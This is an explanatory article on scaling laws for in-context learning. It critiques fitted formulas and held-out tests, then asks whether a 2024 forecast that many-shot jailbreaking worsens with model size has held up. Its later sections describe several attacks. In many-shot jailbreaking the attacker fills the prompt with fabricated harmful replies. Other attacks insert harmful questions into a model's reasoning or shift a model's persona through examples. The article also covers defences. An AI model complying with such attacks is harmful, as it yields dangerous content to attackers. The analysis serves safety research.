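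The fitted constant K is negative, so the formula would eventually predict a negative loss. Loss can't be negative, so the formula must fail at some larger size or amount of training, and Qiao and colleagues therefore call it a "finite-range empirical law". They also tried versions with K at zero or above, but these forecast less well overall. The version with a negative K was the best at forecasting a model 3.4 times larger, but that doesn't show whether it would hold for one 100 times larger. If they compared the versions on the same held-out models, the published error is also slightly too low, because they chose the formula partly for its success on those models.

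Versions in which the three quantities interact also forecast less well. So a given amount of long-sequence training seems to have lowered the loss by about the same number of nats at every model size in this range.

This law predicts loss on long text, but it doesn't predict how well a model learns from examples in its prompt. D_l counts training tokens, and every test text was about 32,000 tokens long, so the formula has no variable for prompt length. A model that can recall a name from 20,000 tokens earlier may still need many examples to learn a new rule.

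### Training compute and prompt length in one formula

Montgomery, Park and colleagues came closer to forecasting an in-context curve in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*. They tested 12 versions of Llama 2, consisting of the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models with six context windows each, from about 4,000 to 131,000 tokens. The prompts contained up to 511 worked examples of arithmetic problems, common-sense questions or translations into English. For each task, the researchers fitted

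score = [1 − exp(−A·(T/T₀)^a)] × [1 − exp(−B·(m/m₀)^b)] × penalty

Here T is the training compute and m is the number of tokens in the prompt. Each bracket rises from 0 towards 1 as its variable grows. The penalty leaves the score almost unchanged while the prompt fits in the context window, and pushes it sharply towards 0 once the prompt exceeds that window. The score is the share of correct answers, except for translation, where it measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 1.

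The fitted formula missed the measured scores by an average of 1.0 point out of 100 on arithmetic, 3.7 on common sense and 0.7 on translation. Without the penalty, the average error on arithmetic rises to 2.9 points.

These small errors are weak evidence about the effect of compute. A and T₀ act as a single constant, because a change in one can exactly offset a change in the other, so the compute bracket has two adjustable constants. The data contain effectively only two amounts of compute, one for each model size, because extending the windows added less than 0.2%. Two constants can match two values almost exactly, whatever the true relationship is, so only models outside the fit can test this part of the formula.

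Prompt length is easier to test because the data cover many lengths. Montgomery and colleagues refitted the formula using only prompts of up to 10,000 tokens, then used it to predict the results for longer ones.

| Task | Average error, fit to all prompts | Average error on prompts over 10,000 tokens, fit to shorter ones |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.010 | 0.017 |
| Common sense | 0.037 | 0.067 |
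| Translation | 0.007 | 0.006 |

The forecast is impressive on arithmetic, where additional examples kept helping for longest. Translation is easier to forecast because its scores level off early, and predicting no further change might have done just as well. Four of the 12 versions also have context windows shorter than 10,000 tokens, so every held-out prompt is too long for them and the formula correctly predicts a score near zero. The published averages combine these easy predictions with the harder ones.

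### Does the formula assume that larger models gain more?

In points, it does. If f is the value of the compute bracket and g(m) the value of the context bracket, lengthening the prompt from m₁ to m₂ tokens raises the score by

f·[g(m₂) − g(m₁)]

A model with a higher f therefore gains more from any added context. For arithmetic, the published constants give an f of about 0.13 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.16 for the 13-billion one. Under the formula, the larger model's gain is about 17% bigger along the whole curve, and it reaches any given score with a shorter prompt. But g doesn't depend on model size, so both models reach any given fraction of their own maximum, such as half, at the same prompt length.

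Montgomery and colleagues chose a product of compute and context because they regard the two as complementary. They argue that more context helps only as far as a model can use it. This is plausible for difficult tasks, but a product rules out results like those on TriviaQA, where the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model gained more than twice as many points from examples as the 175-billion-parameter one. Qiu expects some gains from context to shrink as models improve. He thinks context that helps a model arrange information should often lose value, while information that didn't exist during training should keep it. Examples that mainly show how to format an answer probably lose value too, because a stronger model is more likely to get the format right without them.

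The Llama 2 data can't show whether the larger model gains more from examples or only starts higher. Under the fitted formula, the gap between the two sizes on arithmetic grows from nothing to at most about 2.3 points as the prompt gets longer. A formula with a constant gap of half that size would differ from each model's curve by no more than about 0.6 points, which is less than the average error of the original fit.

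### From Llama 2 to other models

Montgomery and colleagues also compared the formula's forecasts with the scores of five models that were not used in the fit. In the table, a positive number means the model scored higher than forecast. The second column gives the model's training compute as a multiple of the largest amount for any model in the fit.

| Model | Relative compute | Arithmetic (points) | Common sense (points) | Translation (points) |
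|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.16 | +6.6 | +26.0 | +5.9 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.25 | +5.7 | +0.8 | −5.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.6 | +6.9 | +5.1 | +1.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 5.4 | −0.2 | −3.1 | −2.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 13 | +2.4 | −9.9 | −5.4 |

The Llama 2 70B result is the best evidence that performance can be extrapolated to larger models within a family. At the same prompt length, the formula implies an arithmetic score about 1.5 times that of the 13-billion-parameter model, and its prediction was within 0.2 points of the actual score. The errors on the other two tasks were larger but still modest.

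The remaining models are from different families and also newer than Llama 2, so the test can't separate the effect of a new family from that of newer training. Montgomery and colleagues describe the overall results as good generalisation, with many errors near or below five points, but five points is a lot when scores are low. By the published constants, Qwen2.5 0.5B should score no more than about 11% on arithmetic. It scored 5.7 points above its forecast, beating it by roughly half or more. On translation, it reached only about half its forecast. A better estimate of its training compute couldn't fix both errors, because a higher estimate would improve the arithmetic forecast but worsen the translation forecast.

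The Gemma 2 results are more worrying for forecasting across model sizes. On common-sense tasks, the smallest model scored 26 points above its forecast and the largest scored 9.9 points below, so the formula overstated the improvement between them by 36 points. If every Gemma model had beaten its forecast by the same amount, measuring one would have been enough to correct the forecasts for the others, but the formula got the trend with compute wrong.

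The five models span a factor of about 83 in training compute, although the paper claims that the formula holds across three orders of magnitude. The largest used only 13 times as much compute as the most compute-intensive model in the fit. Each model was tested at a single prompt length, about 32,000 tokens for Qwen2.5 and 4,000 for the rest. The comparison therefore checks the height of each curve at only one point, and can't show whether Llama 2 70B learned from additional examples at the predicted rate.

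Even a small change in training can make a forecast less accurate. Montgomery and colleagues compared their 7-billion-parameter model with a window of about 32,000 tokens to another developer's version of the same model. Their version was trained on an additional 0.8 billion tokens of old books, while the other used a different method of extending the window and about 1.5 billion additional tokens of varied text. Total training compute was almost identical. On common sense, the other version scored 7.9 points above its forecast, and theirs scored 1.4 points above. The two did about equally well on translation and differed by only about a point on arithmetic. The researchers conclude that the extension method has little effect. The common-sense result suggests that the choice of text may matter more, though the experiment changed both at once.

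They acknowledge that their formula leaves out training data, post-training and model design, and they expect these factors to change the constants but not necessarily the structure. Even if they are right, someone would have to measure the constants again on the new generation of models, which limits how far ahead the formula can forecast. They also warn that the formula's assumptions may fail for many-shot jailbreaking and for models trained with far more compute. The formula is therefore a poor basis for forecasting how the largest new models will respond to harmful examples.

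### Thresholds and reversals

Forecasting larger models from smaller ones assumes that they differ only in degree, and it fails when an ability is missing below a certain size. In the toy experiments of Arora and colleagues, models with one or two layers showed no in-context learning, so the researchers left them out when averaging the errors of their fits. A forecaster with only those two models would have seen flat curves and had no reason to expect an improvement at three layers.

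General loss did little to predict the jump in in-context learning. At equal training compute, the loss on new text was 1.348 nats for two layers and 1.341 for three. The loss fell by 0.132 nats from one layer to two, but in-context learning didn't appear. The jump wasn't caused by right-or-wrong scoring, because the researchers measured the probability of the correct symbol.

Thresholds also differ between abilities in the same models. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports on language models of several sizes. The smallest, with 179 million parameters, could answer questions about facts it had learned, though less accurately than the larger ones. Mathematical reasoning appeared only in models with at least 546 million parameters. The models learned these abilities during pretraining, not from a prompt, but the results show why a smooth trend in one skill does not guarantee a smooth trend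 in another.

Larger models can also do worse than smaller ones. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers asked a harmless question, then inserted into the model's reasoning a harmful question and a short prompt to answer it. The smallest model in every family was the most robust, so a forecast that resistance increases with ability would have been wrong.

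A trend can reverse when an effect has two causes that change with model size in opposite directions. Kukreja and colleagues found that the pull of a false statement shrank with model size (exponent −0.33), while that of a random word grew (exponent +0.22). Suppose another unwanted effect is the sum of two parts that follow these exponents, and that in a model with 100 million parameters the shrinking part is 8 and the growing part is 0.5. A forecaster measures the effect in models with 1 billion and 10 billion parameters and extends a power law through the results.

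| Parameters | Actual effect | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 4.6 | (measured) |
| 10 billion | 3.1 | (measured) |
| 100 billion | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| 1 trillion | 4.2 | 1.5 |

The effect stops falling just beyond the largest measured model and then grows, even though both of its parts continue their earlier trends. In this example, the effect already falls more slowly between 1 and 10 billion parameters than between 100 million and 1 billion. Such a slowdown could be an early sign of a reversal, but it could also mean that the effect is approaching a floor.

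Model size can also change how additional examples affect the result. For a related kind of attack, *In-Context Representation Hijacking* (2025) reports that larger models needed fewer examples but that longer lists were more likely to trigger a refusal. A forecast based on a small model's rising curve would miss the resulting decline in attack success.

### What became of a 2024 forecast

Anil and colleagues announced their results on many-shot jailbreaking on 2 April 2024. They used the larger exponents in the Claude 2.0 family to forecast that the attack would work better on larger models unless developers solved the problem without harming the models' capabilities.

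More than two years later, it's possible to look for evidence, but the forecast is hard to score because it doesn't specify a date, a range of model sizes or a measure of effectiveness. The exception also means that a resistant large model wouldn't prove the forecast wrong if a successful defence were the reason.

The weakness persists in models newer than Claude 2.0. Ackerman and Panickssery found the same power-law relationship in Llama 3.1 8B, released in 2024, before they trained their defence. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (September 2026) reported that harmful replies still increased with the number of harmful examples in every model tested, including recent models from OpenAI and Google. These results show that developers had not solved the problem everywhere, but curves can rise at every model size without being steeper in larger models.

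Bigelow and colleagues provide the most favourable later evidence about size. In their experiments, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model adopted undesirable personality traits after far fewer examples than smaller models needed. The 8-billion version belongs to the same family, so comparing the two is better controlled than comparing models from different developers. But a yes-or-no answer about narcissism is very different from a detailed harmful reply, and two sizes can't establish a trend.

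Comparisons between different developers' models are less informative. In the original study, about 128 examples were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B give the undesirable answers on personality questions. We can't tell from that number whether the 7-billion or the 70-billion-parameter model needed fewer examples. Arora and colleagues later tested models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, but they fitted each one separately and didn't use the smaller models to predict the larger ones.

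Defences make it harder to judge whether the exception in the forecast applies. Ackerman and Panickssery flattened most of the curves of an 8-billion-parameter model with little loss to its other abilities. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) reports that its defence greatly reduced harmful replies while largely preserving usefulness, both in open models and in models available only through a developer's service. If such defences work on the largest models and at every prompt length, the exception applies.

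Tests of commercial systems face another problem, because developers can block an attack without changing the model. By the time Anil and colleagues announced their results, Anthropic had added safeguards to its systems. If a newer, larger system refuses a long harmful prompt, its model may be more resistant, or a separate filter may have stopped the prompt first. A system may also fail on long prompts for reasons unrelated to learning from examples. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, by Kim, Lee and colleagues, found that prompt length mattered more than harmful content in the examples.

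Safety tests with long conversations don't settle the question either. For its 2025 system card on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic had automated auditors hold conversations that usually lasted 32 turns, and extended some to 100. The extra turns revealed little more concerning behaviour. But these conversations differ from many-shot jailbreaking, in which the attacker writes the model's earlier replies and makes all of them harmful. In a conversation, the model usually writes its own replies, so each refusal gives it another example of refusing.

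So far, the evidence neither confirms nor contradicts the forecast about size. A fair test would use several sizes of one recent open family with the same post-training and no external filter. It would also have to define size, which is harder than it was for Claude 2.0 because some newer models contain many groups of parameters and use only a few of them for each token. Qwen3-VL 30B-A3B, for instance, has about 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion at a time. It is larger than an 8-billion-parameter model by total parameters but smaller by parameters used per token, so the same result could support the forecast or count against it, depending on the definition.
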